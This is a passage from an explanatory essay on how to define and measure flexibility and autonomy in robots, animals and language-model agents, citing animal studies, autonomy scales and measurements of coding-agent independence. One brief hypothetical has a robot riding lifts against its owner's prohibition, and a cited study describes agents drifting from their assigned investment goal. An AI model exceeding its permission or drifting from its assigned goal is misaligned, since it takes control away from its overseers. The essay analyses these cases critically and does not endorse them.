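| 50% | infinite | 20 hours | none |
| 78% | infinite | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | infinite | 20 hours | infinite |

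Mayer and colleagues set the adaptation cost to infinity when no suitable configuration exists or the system cannot find one. A alone stays at a 10% success rate, so its cost is infinite in every row. If the system includes the engineers, A's cost is 20 hours. B succeeds only 80% of the time even on an ordinary day in a familiar building, so it presumably cannot meet a 90% requirement, and it is the more flexible robot only for a customer who can accept its success rate.

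Infinite costs also distort averages. If a new building came up once in a thousand tasks, A's expected adaptation cost would still be infinite, and A would have the same adaptability as a machine that never adapted to anything.

Task richness, which Mayer and colleagues propose as a measure of the diversity of tasks, avoids this. It is the expected number of tasks, drawn at random from the context, that a system can complete before the total cost of adapting to them and performing them reaches a budget b. Suppose that every task is a new building, the required success rate is 78%, the budget is 50 hours and only adaptation counts towards it. A with its engineers can then handle two buildings, B can handle 24, and A alone can handle none. An hour of an engineer's work counts the same here as an hour of a robot's driving, but a company that pays the engineers might weight them differently.

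Adapting isn't always worthwhile. When one configuration works for every task, though not very well, Mayer and colleagues recommend adapting only if the cost of adapting plus the running cost afterwards is lower than the running cost without it. B could start work in the new building at once and succeed with 60% of deliveries, or explore for two hours first and then succeed with 78%. If B delivers nothing while exploring and otherwise attempts parcels at a steady rate, exploring leads to more deliveries only if B stays for more than about eight hours and 40 minutes, so it is better not to adapt for a single afternoon.

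The weak point of the whole scheme is the word "related" in its definition of flexibility. Task richness counts ten floors of one tower as ten tasks, and an office, a hospital and a warehouse as three. To correct for this, Mayer and colleagues define task diversity, which replaces the count n with a length:

length = 1 + d(t₁, t₂) + d(t₂, t₃) + … + d(tₙ₋₁, tₙ)

The function d is the distance between tasks, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. Mayer and colleagues call relatedness "inherently difficult to measure". In their view, it depends on how similar the procedures for solving the tasks are, which one can hardly know in advance. Experts can estimate it, but their estimates may be wrong.

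The distance may also differ between systems. For A, which depends on its map, a mirror image of the old building could be as different from the original as a hospital is, while for B it might be nearly the same. Measuring the distance by how difficult it is for a system to adapt would not help, because a system that struggled with every small change would then get credit for covering large distances.

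### Reversal learning in birds

Researchers on animal behaviour have a similar problem with the word "flexibility". Jean-Nicolas Audet and Louis Lefebvre complained in 2017 that "behavioural flexibility" covers too many non-equivalent traits, which can lead to misconceptions about animals' cognitive abilities. Experimental psychologists had used the term for performance on a few laboratory tests, including tests of self-control. Behavioural ecologists then extended it to differences in personality and innovation. In *Behavioral flexibility*, Lea, Chow and colleagues (2020) found uses that ranged from saying only that animals do not always act on instinct, to describing differences between species in how readily they invent ways of finding food.

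The evidence is mixed on whether all these measures reflect one ability. If they did, animals that did well on one should do well on the others. *Behavioral flexibility is manipulable and it improves flexibility and innovativeness* (Logan, Lukas and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which flexibility was associated with better problem solving in grey squirrels and worse problem solving in Indian mynas, and was unrelated to problem solving in great-tailed grackles. None of those studies had tried to change an animal's flexibility to see what else changed.

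Logan and colleagues used reversal learning, one of the oldest tests of flexibility, with wild grackles that they caught in Arizona and kept temporarily in aviaries. A bird chose between a light grey and a dark grey tube, only one of which held food. Once it had chosen correctly in 17 of its last 20 trials, the experimenters moved the food to the other shade and counted the trials until the bird met the same standard. They randomly assigned birds to two groups. Birds in one group repeated reversals until they passed two in a row, each within 50 trials. Birds in the control group had a single reversal, followed by a similar number of trials with two yellow tubes that both held food.

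The groups began at about the same level, with medians of 75 trials (trained) and 70 trials (control) for the first reversal. By the last reversal, the trained birds' median had fallen to 40. Logan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this improvement follows from the design, because a bird could finish the training only by getting faster. The later puzzle-box tests are better evidence. A plastic box had four ways to reach one piece of food: opening a window, pulling a string, and pushing or twisting a small shovel. After a bird had used one option three times, the experimenters disabled that option. Birds that had been faster on their last reversal also switched to another option sooner and solved more of the options.

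Reversal learning mainly tests switching between known responses, since the bird can look into either tube from the start. It also involves learning, because only the missing food signals the change. An animal might learn the general rule that when one tube stops holding food, the other starts. A bird that followed this rule would switch after one unrewarded choice and pass in about 20 trials. But all the trained grackles shifted gradually to the newly rewarded shade in every reversal, so they seem to have become quicker at relearning without adopting the rule.

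The puzzle box comes closer to testing new means to an old end, because the bird has to find another way to the same food. Logan and colleagues also used a second box, carved from a log. Scores on the two boxes tended to agree, but with only six and 12 birds in the comparisons, neither correlation was statistically significant. In a touchscreen version of the reversal test, four grackles needed hundreds more trials than with the tubes, and the team abandoned that version. A score therefore depends on the apparatus as well as the animal's flexibility.

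### Telling a goal from a habit

In a reversal, the animal still wants the food but has to change how it gets it. An experimenter can instead keep the method the same and change how much the animal values the food. The animal's response then shows whether it was acting to get the food.

Adams and Dickinson reported the classic version in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with a drug that made the rats ill. In experiments of this kind, comparison animals receive the pellets and the drug at separate times, so they have no reason to connect the two. Finally, the animals get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets.

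Withholding the pellets is essential because, if pressing still delivered them, a rat could learn from the unpleasant taste to stop, and any animal that learns from punishment would pass. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets make it ill. A rat that combines them presses less, and psychologists call its pressing a goal-directed action. If a rat keeps pressing even though it would refuse to eat the pellets, its pressing is a habit, which the lever and its surroundings trigger regardless of the pellets' current value.

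Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less, and many later experiments had the same result. But the pressing seldom stops altogether, so it may be partly habit. Long training often makes animals insensitive to the change in value, though not always. In one series of experiments, animals that could earn food only during a 30-second signal were still goal-directed after 66 sessions, but habits appeared when the signal lasted eight minutes. So whether a response is a habit depends on how the animal learned it as well as how often it has practised.

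An agent can choose new means to an old end only if it treats the means as means, and outcome devaluation tests whether it does. Suppose the company tells its robots that it no longer wants parcels delivered to an empty desk. A robot that drives there to make a useful delivery will stop going, while one that drives there out of habit will continue until somebody retrains it. The two would behave the same way before the announcement, just as getting the coin and running to the right coincided during training in CoinRun.

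*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to run the test on an agent built on a language model. The experimenter first trains the agent through the consequences of its actions, then either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Telling the agent makes the test much easier to pass, because a language model may stop simply by following the instruction. According to the paper, an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little, and researchers also have to intervene on its internal workings.

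Other tests of goal-directedness have the same problem. One way *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models is by counting how many times they repeat a height measurement before settling on an estimate. The paper acknowledges that a model can get stuck in a loop of repeated outputs, which would give it a high score for persistence.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found both goal-directed and habitual behaviour in one agent. In a grid where a key opened the door to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But useless keys also influenced the agent. The researchers suggest that it had learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress.

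### The wasp at the burrow

Philosophers often illustrate inflexible behaviour with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version of the story, one experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp repeated the check every time. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to be mechanical.

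Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in an 1879 essay, which also described a second colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on an American species, and their wasp stopped making the extra visit after four to seven removals. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, mentioned Fabre's and the Peckhams' results in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result.

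Later, larger studies also had mixed results. In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten pulled the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she tested 14 of the wasps again, four kept repeating the visit and five stopped.

The repetition may also be useful. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner noticed in 1959 that some wasps of a related genus use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they would have to learn to turn round outside to skip it. He also watched a wasp change her method to reach the same goal. Her caterpillar slid away six times on a sandy slope, and on the seventh attempt she held it in the middle instead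 of at the front, braked it with her legs and got it in.

Keijzer also objects that the test concerns only a tiny part of what the animal does. In a 1941 study, a related wasp looked after several nests at once. She inspected each one and used what she found to adjust how many caterpillars she brought that day and even the next.

His criticism shows that "the wasp is inflexible" needs the same kind of limits as "the robot is robust". The claim must specify which species, which part of the behaviour, and how many repetitions count as failure. With a cut-off of three repetitions, most of these wasps would count as inflexible, while with a cut-off of 40, only the ones in Fabre's stubborn colonies would. The criticism does not show that the wasps are flexible in general, because 12 of Brockmann's 31 wasps did behave as in the story.

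### Rule switching in language models

Psychologists often use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to assess switching in people. The subject matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of correct answers the experimenter changes the rule without saying so.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the test to ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row. Models had 64 guesses to complete six rules in the easy version, and 96 guesses to complete eight in the hard version, which added background colour. Each completed rule scored five divided by the number of guesses it took, each unfinished rule scored zero, and the final score was the average over all the rules.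 A subject who keeps to the old rule until it fails will usually make at least one mistake after each change, which limits the score for the new rule to five-sixths, or about 0.83.

Eleven people scored 0.782 on average, and 0.838 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could. More models reached the human range on card sorting than on the study's tests of abstract reasoning and spatial working memory, though the models did better with written descriptions than with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that switching rules is easier for current models than the other tasks.

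Most of the weaker models' mistakes with pictures came after a model had found the right rule, when it either stopped following that rule or returned to one that the feedback had shown to be wrong. Abandoning a rule that still works is a failure to persist, and more variability would make it worse.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), an earlier study, found much less ability to switch. Language models sorted 102 items in a chat after being given an example of each rule and a warning that the rule would change. Every model was substantially less accurate than people, and accuracy did not improve with more turns under a new rule. Newer models may explain the difference between the two studies, but the instructions and scores also differed. In both studies, a model trained on descriptions of card sorting, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, may be prepared for a hidden change of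 rule before the first card appears.

Models have also taken reversal tests much like the grackles'. *S1CogBench* (2026) gave several decision models repeated choices between options whose payoffs changed over time, and compared the first five trials after a reversal with trials 15 to 19. Jev chose the new best option in 36.7% of the early trials and 85.0% of the later ones, and Intern went from 42.0% to 91.3%. Four others chose it in 42.7% to 55.0% of the later trials. Minitaur picked the same option in all 800 trials, but its rate of correct choices still rose and fell because that option was sometimes the better one, so a chart of the rate would look like changing behaviour.

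Results can also vary between runs of one model. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, on a task with two options. One option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. After the swap, Centaur on average shifted only weakly to the better option, and in some runs it never shifted. Its training data had included a similar task with several reversals, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this result.

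All these tests concern switching between known responses, whereas *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) examines a switch between goals. Agents managed an investment portfolio with goals such as maximising profit or minimising emissions. After runs in which the goal had switched, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. Agents that no longer stated the assigned goal nearly always stated a blend of it and the competing goal, such as a portfolio that balanced profit against emissions. Only GPT-4o mini ever named the competing goal outright. An agent that blends an old goal with a new one has switched only partly, though what it says about its goal may not match how it invests.

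*Δτ-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing new means to an old end, together with the learning of new responses. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, in which agents serve simulated users while the available software tools change. Even when the user's request is familiar, an agent that repeats its earlier procedure can fail because the tool has changed or a better one has appeared. The best agent completed 42.3% of the tasks. Working out how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of flexibility would also require the same agents' success rates on the same tasks with unchanged tools.

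## Autonomy as independence from others

On ordinary days, robot A calls for human help once in 100 deliveries and robot B calls 12 times, so A seems more autonomous. In a new building, B seems more autonomous because it explores by itself, while A waits for engineers to map the building. These judgements are compatible because they concern different helpers and different work. A needs little help from office staff during deliveries, but a lot from engineers before it can start work there.

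A claim of independence therefore has to name the other party and the matter.

### Independent of whom, and in what matter

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone included both limits in their account of autonomy in social agents, which rely on one another and give one another orders. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, summarises the account as a triplet (X, Y, B), meaning that agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. Castelfranchi and Falcone connect autonomy with dependence, which is a relation between agents but also follows from an agent's internal workings. A depends on its engineers for a map because it has no software for making one. If they installed such software, A would no longer depend on them for maps, although the engineers themselves would not have changed.

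A triplet makes it easier to notice when an apparent gain in autonomy is only a change of helper. Suppose the building's owner installs cameras that send B the position of every obstacle, and B's calls to the staff fall from 12 to two. B now depends less on the staff, but it depends on the cameras. Kernbach (2011), in *Robot Companions*, distinguishes strong autonomy, in which a robot does its own sensing, computation and movement, from weak autonomy, in which it shares some of this work with other robots or a central computer.

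The other party can direct the agent or help it. A receptionist directs B by telling it which corridor to take, and helps B by moving a trolley out of its way. A company that wants to save staff time would like B to need less direction and less help, while one that worries about control may want B to need less help but still follow directions.

Sanchis rejects the idea that an agent has a single overall amount of autonomy. Wooldridge and Jennings required an autonomous agent to have control over its actions and internal state, but Sanchis objects that people do not fully control either and yet undoubtedly have some autonomy. He attributes this paradox to treating the agent as an undivided whole. Bryson makes a similar point about countries in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*. A nation's autonomy is the extent to which it controls what happens within its borders, and no nation has complete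 control, because other nations affect its costs and its access to resources.

Sanchis instead ties autonomy to an attribute, a simple property such as mobility or the ability to copy itself. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose among several policies for using it and can change the policy while running. The choice must also be nondeterministic, so that the same inputs can lead to different choices.

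To try this out, Sanchis built a program that moved between computers on a network and collected the names of their users. It had two policies for moving, a jump to a random machine and a circular tour. An ordinary rule first picked a policy or kept the current one. A random draw then left that choice unchanged, replaced it with the random jump or cancelled the move, which ended the program. Sanchis counts the program as autonomous in mobility but not in perception, for which it had only one policy. A thermostat, which has no policies to choose from, is not autonomous on this account.

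Autonomy probably doesn't require the random draw, because an agent can be predictable without being under anybody's control. A robot that always takes the shortest free corridor may take orders from no one, and adding a coin toss would make it harder to predict but no more independent. Sanchis includes the draw to protect the agent from recurring commands, and says that without it the agent would be a simple program. He also deliberately leaves out the other party, to avoid the complications of a second agent. His phrase "with regard to" is still useful without the random draw, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's triplet includes the missing party.

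Neither proposal settles how to measure the degree of independence. For Sanchis, an agent either is or isn't autonomous with regard to an attribute. Barber and colleagues, whose model he also describes, use four levels and apply them to each goal separately. An agent may carry out another's orders, work with others towards a common goal, plan and carry out its own actions, or plan for itself and for others. An agent that reaches the last level has gained authority over others, which is different from being more independent of them.

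### Levels of autonomy

Engineers usually express degrees of autonomy as a scale of numbered levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 proposed ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines. At level 1 the person makes every decision. From level 2 to level 4 the computer does more of the choosing, going from listing options to recommending one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts by itself, and it tells the person afterwards always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

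In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the model by applying levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A cockpit warning system, for example, can gather and analyse information by itself and leave the pilot to choose an action and carry it out.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in cars from level 0 to level 5 in its standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car does all the driving under stated conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car can also bring itself to safety if something goes wrong, so it needs no driver under those conditions,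 and at level 5 it is not limited to those conditions. The standard advises against calling such cars "autonomous", partly because they may depend on communication with systems outside the car.

For software agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role. Their example is an agent that helps to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the model, the tools and the request are the same at every level:

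- operator: the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises documents on request;
- collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it;
- consultant: the agent leads and asks which literature to explore further, and the user can request changes but may not be able to take over;
- approver: the agent asks only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or before a consequential step;
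- observer: the agent produces the whole report, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that often asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

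Lassiter and Bent describe three more scales, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by Morris and colleagues, and by the OECD. All six scales run from little autonomy to a lot, but they differ in what changes as autonomy increases.

| Scale | What changes between levels | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | who chooses, who can stop the action, who hears about it | the person decides everything | the computer decides everything |
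| SAE J3016 | share of the driving, who watches the road, who takes over, under which conditions | the driver does all the driving | the car drives itself under all conditions |
| Feng and colleagues | the user's role | operator | observer |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | how many tasks the system does without oversight | a single automated task | all tasks |
| Morris and colleagues | the AI's role | tool | agent |
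| OECD | whether an action needs a person's decision or approval | the system only recommends | the system acts without human involvement |

The label "consultant" means different things in different papers. Morris and colleagues use it for level 2, where the AI gives advice when a person asks for it, while Feng and colleagues use it for level 3, where the AI leads and the person gives the advice.

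### The objection to a single ladder

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that these levels draw attention to the computer, when designers need to work out how the computer and its operator will collaborate. The board proposed assigning each function in a mission to a person or a machine, and letting these assignments change between phases.

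Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues took the objection further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They argued that autonomy has more than one dimension, because the word covers both self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of oneself) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). In its usual building, A is nearly self-sufficient, since it calls for a person only once in 100 deliveries. But if the company dictated every route, A would have hardly any self-directedness, and a single level of autonomy could not describe both properties.

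Sheridan and Verplank's ladder has the same problem. Suppose A chooses its routes without asking and reports every trip afterwards, which puts it at level 7. Suppose B must get approval before each trip, as at level 5, but reports only when asked, as at level 8. B has less freedom than A before a trip and less duty to report after it. The ladder has no place for B because its levels remove the need for approval before they remove the duty to report.

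Ladders remain useful for assigning responsibility. The driver of a level 2 car has to watch the road, while the driver of a level 3 car may look away but has to take over when the car signals them to. Regulators need a boundary like this, even if several variables change between the two levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites J3016 as an example of how levels can anchor regulation and industry practice where safety is critical.

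Feng and colleagues propose a similar use for software agents. A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, instructions, tools and environment. The certificate would need renewal if the developer added a tool or moved the agent to another environment.

The defence works only if the responsible person can carry out the duties assigned at that level. Feng and colleagues worry that users who act as approvers will lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes. These users would still be formally responsible but would no longer supervise the agent. Even if a ladder assigns duties well, that is no reason to treat its levels as a measure of independence, the practice that the Defense Science Board and Bradshaw and colleagues criticised.

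### Ability, permission and practice

In many disputes about how autonomous an agent is, people confuse three quantities. Ability is what the agent could do alone, permission is what its owner or user allows it to do alone, and practice is what it actually does alone. Suppose B can operate the lifts, but the company forbids it to use them without an escort. B then has the ability to ride alone but not the permission, and if it obeys, it never does so in practice. A may have permission to work in every building the company owns, but this is of little use in a building it has no map of.

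Feng and colleagues propose a test for their levels that mixes these quantities. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a pass mark, it counts as level 5, with the user as observer. Otherwise, they repeat the test with increasing user involvement until the agent passes. This finds the least help the agent needs to succeed, so it measures ability. But Feng and colleagues define the levels by how the designer intended the agent to operate, which is closer to permission.

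The running example lacks the figures needed for this test, because its success rates may include deliveries in which a person helped. Suppose the pass mark is 78% on ordinary days and a robot calls at most once per delivery. Without help, B would deliver between 68% of parcels, if all 12 of its calls prevented a failed delivery, and 80%, if none did, so it could pass or fail. A would deliver 94% or 95% and pass either way.

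A robot can also do more on its own than it is permitted to do. Suppose B began riding the lifts without an escort while the company still forbade it. B would score higher on a scale of autonomy that measured only how much a robot does without people, but the company would have a reason to take it out of service.

### What a call for help shows

Lassiter and Bent give two formulas for how often people intervene:

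intervention rate = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

interventions per step = Σ Hᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

N is the number of tasks. For task i, hᵢ is 1 if a person intervened and 0 if not, Hᵢ is the number of interventions, and Tᵢ is the number of steps. An agent that needs help once in every 100-step task and one that needs help once in every five-step task both have an intervention rate of 1, but their per-step rates are 0.01 and 0.2, respectively.

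Both formulas count approvals as well as corrections. If a company required a person to approve every step, even an agent that never made a mistake would have the highest possible rate. The rate would then reflect the company's rules rather than the agent's abilities.

A low call rate is also ambiguous when the agent itself decides whether to call. On an ordinary day, A loses five of 100 parcels and calls once, so it loses at least four without calling. B loses 20 and calls 12 times, so it loses at least eight without calling. Here A's low call rate seems to reflect competence, since A also has fewer unreported failures than B.

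Nobody counted calls when a corridor was blocked, but suppose A still called only once per 100 deliveries. It would lose 60 parcels, at least 59 of them without a call. Its call rate would be the same as on an ordinary day but would now reflect a failure to notice trouble. If B called 30 times in the same corridor and lost 25 parcels, it might have reported every loss. The company would probably prefer B there, even though B would look far less independent.

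To tell whether the robot doesn't call because it is competent or because it fails to notice problems, the company could record for each delivery whether the robot called and whether the parcel arrived. A parcel that goes astray without a call is clear evidence that the robot missed something. Parcels that arrive after a call are harder to interpret, because the robot might have managed alone. The company could find out only by leaving a random share of the calls unanswered and counting how many of those parcels still arrive.

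People's impressions of a machine are not a good substitute for such records. Bryson reports a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot more transparent helped people understand it better and made it seem less autonomous.

### How much independence people give coding agents

Permission and practice are easier to study in products that people already use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude AI models. Some were in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and others were in products that outside customers had built on the models.

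One measure of autonomy in practice was turn duration, the time Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model that did the same work with the same independence would have shorter turns and so appear less autonomous.

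The researchers measured permission by users' use of automatic approval. Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. So as users gain experience, Claude Code becomes more autonomous by the approval measure but less autonomous by the interruption measure. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

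Claude Code also limits its own independence. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. This suggests that it can partly recognise when it is uncertain. As with B's calls, the number of stops does not show whether they came at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

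Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. It argues that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than ability, such as growing trust, must have contributed. It also points out that among its staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of a set of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warns that this figure is not directly comparable with turn duration, because it measures the time a person would need and METR's tests involve no interaction with users.

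An overhang is plausible, but these figures do not show how large it is. Staff may have intervened less because the models improved, in which case their use of the models was keeping up with the models' ability. To test this directly, researchers could take tasks in which users normally intervene, run some of them without intervention, and compare the results.

Outside Claude Code, the researchers studied tool calls, single actions such as running a program or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude made these classifications. The researchers also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, so some agents may be less independent than they appeared.

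A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives the clearest support for specifying the matter in which an agent is independent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude Code was therefore largely independent of its users in how to do the work and much less so in what work to do. An average over all decisions would hide this difference and would also depend on how finely the classifier divided the work.

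Users who knew more about the task also got more work from each instruction. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's led to about 12. The amount of independent work therefore depends partly on the user.

### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act uses autonomy to define what it regulates. Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on machines, and its makers design it to work with "varying levels of autonomy". Once in use, it "may exhibit adaptiveness", but it does not have to. It must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, most AI agents meet this definition.

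The article does not specify a scale or a minimum level. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition interpret autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. They exclude systems that work only with full manual control, but a system that needs a person to enter its data can still qualify if it produces the output by itself. A program that only recommends actions therefore has enough autonomy for the Act, although it is at the lowest level of the OECD's scale. A thermostat also works without manual control, but the requirement to infer excludes it, since the Act's recitals leave out systems that only follow rules written by people.

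Adaptiveness means a system can learn and change its behaviour while in use. The guidelines treat it as optional because the article uses the word "may". B is adaptive and A is not, but this would not exclude A from the definition.

Meeting the definition has few consequences by itself. As *Regulating AI Agents* explains, most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that classification depends largely on what a system is for. An agent that acts alone in a low-risk use may therefore be subject to fewer legal obligations than a program that only recommends which applicants a university should admit.

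## Autonomy as self-government

Whether an agent governs itself depends on whether the goals or norms it acts on are its own. If robot B delivered parcels for a year without asking for help or taking instructions, it would be very independent of the office staff, but it would still be delivering them because the company wants it done. Philosophers have mostly discussed self-government in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces.

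AI researchers draw a similar distinction. In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) describes an agent as having weak autonomy if it chooses the means to a goal that somebody else has set, and strong autonomy if it also sets its own goals and values and can revise them. Researchers agree much less about what makes a goal an agent's own. When the journal *BioSystems* devoted a special issue to clarifying the concept of autonomy, Boden (2008) warned in *Autonomy* that readers should not expect the clarifications to be equivalent, or even consistent.

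### Learning in place of the designer's knowledge

In Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent is more autonomous the more it relies on what it has learned about the world rather than on knowledge its designer built in. Dung adopts this as the criterion for a high level of autonomy in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024). He reasons that if most of an agent's dispositions are innate, its designer still controls much of what it does.

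Robot B, which makes its own maps, is more autonomous than A in this sense. An agent can have some built-in knowledge and still be highly autonomous. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous, even though they are born with a good deal of knowledge, because they behave in varied ways and acquire new preferences during their lives. In his view, an agent has to learn enough to develop behaviour and goals that its designer did not deliberately give it.

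An agent can learn nearly everything it knows and still have a goal that somebody else chose. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. It found moves nobody had taught it, but the developers had chosen its goal of winning.

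A goal also does not become the agent's own just because no designer intended it. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level and ignore the coin, which nobody intended. Dung says a system has a goal, in a minimal sense, if ascribing the goal to it helps predict its behavior, so running to the right was arguably a new goal of the kind he asks for. But it would be odd to conclude that this agent governed itself better than one that had learned to collect coins.

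### Goals that come from motivations

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe's *Autonomy* defines autonomy entirely by the source of an agent's goals. An autonomous agent generates its goals from motivations, which are more basic than goals and do not derive from anything else in the agent. The motivation of greed, for example, does not specify a state of the world to bring about, but it may lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

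Luck and colleagues arrive at this definition through a hierarchy of things in the world. An object has attributes and abilities, and it becomes an agent when it serves somebody's goal. A knife is therefore an agent while a person is cutting a steak with it. This is a much wider use of "agent" than the one adopted here, which requires an agent to sense. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so Luck and colleagues include agents that generate goals from their own motivations. A robot that rivets panels onto an aeroplane is an agent, and if it also has motivations such as hunger and achievement, it is an autonomous agent.

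They represent a motivation as a triple:

⟨m, v, b⟩

Here m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength, and b is true if the strength is fixed and false if it can vary. In an invented example, robot B has the motivations ⟨helpfulness, 0.6, true⟩ and ⟨hunger, 0.2, false⟩, where hunger is a need to recharge that grows by 0.1 for every hour of driving. The strongest motivation takes control, which is one of the rules Luck and colleagues suggest. B drives around delivering parcels for four hours, until both strengths are 0.6. After that hunger is stronger, and B adopts the goal of driving to the charging point without anyone telling it to go there at that moment.

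On this account, depending on others does not reduce an agent's autonomy. In one of Luck and colleagues' examples, Michael is no less autonomous for needing Steve's help to finish a paper. Steve may refuse, because an autonomous agent takes on another's goal only if that serves its own motivations. An autonomous agent may even decide to submit to someone else's authority. Franklin and Graesser's agent, whose only drive is to do what George tells it, would therefore seem to qualify as autonomous, provided that the drive counts as a motivation.

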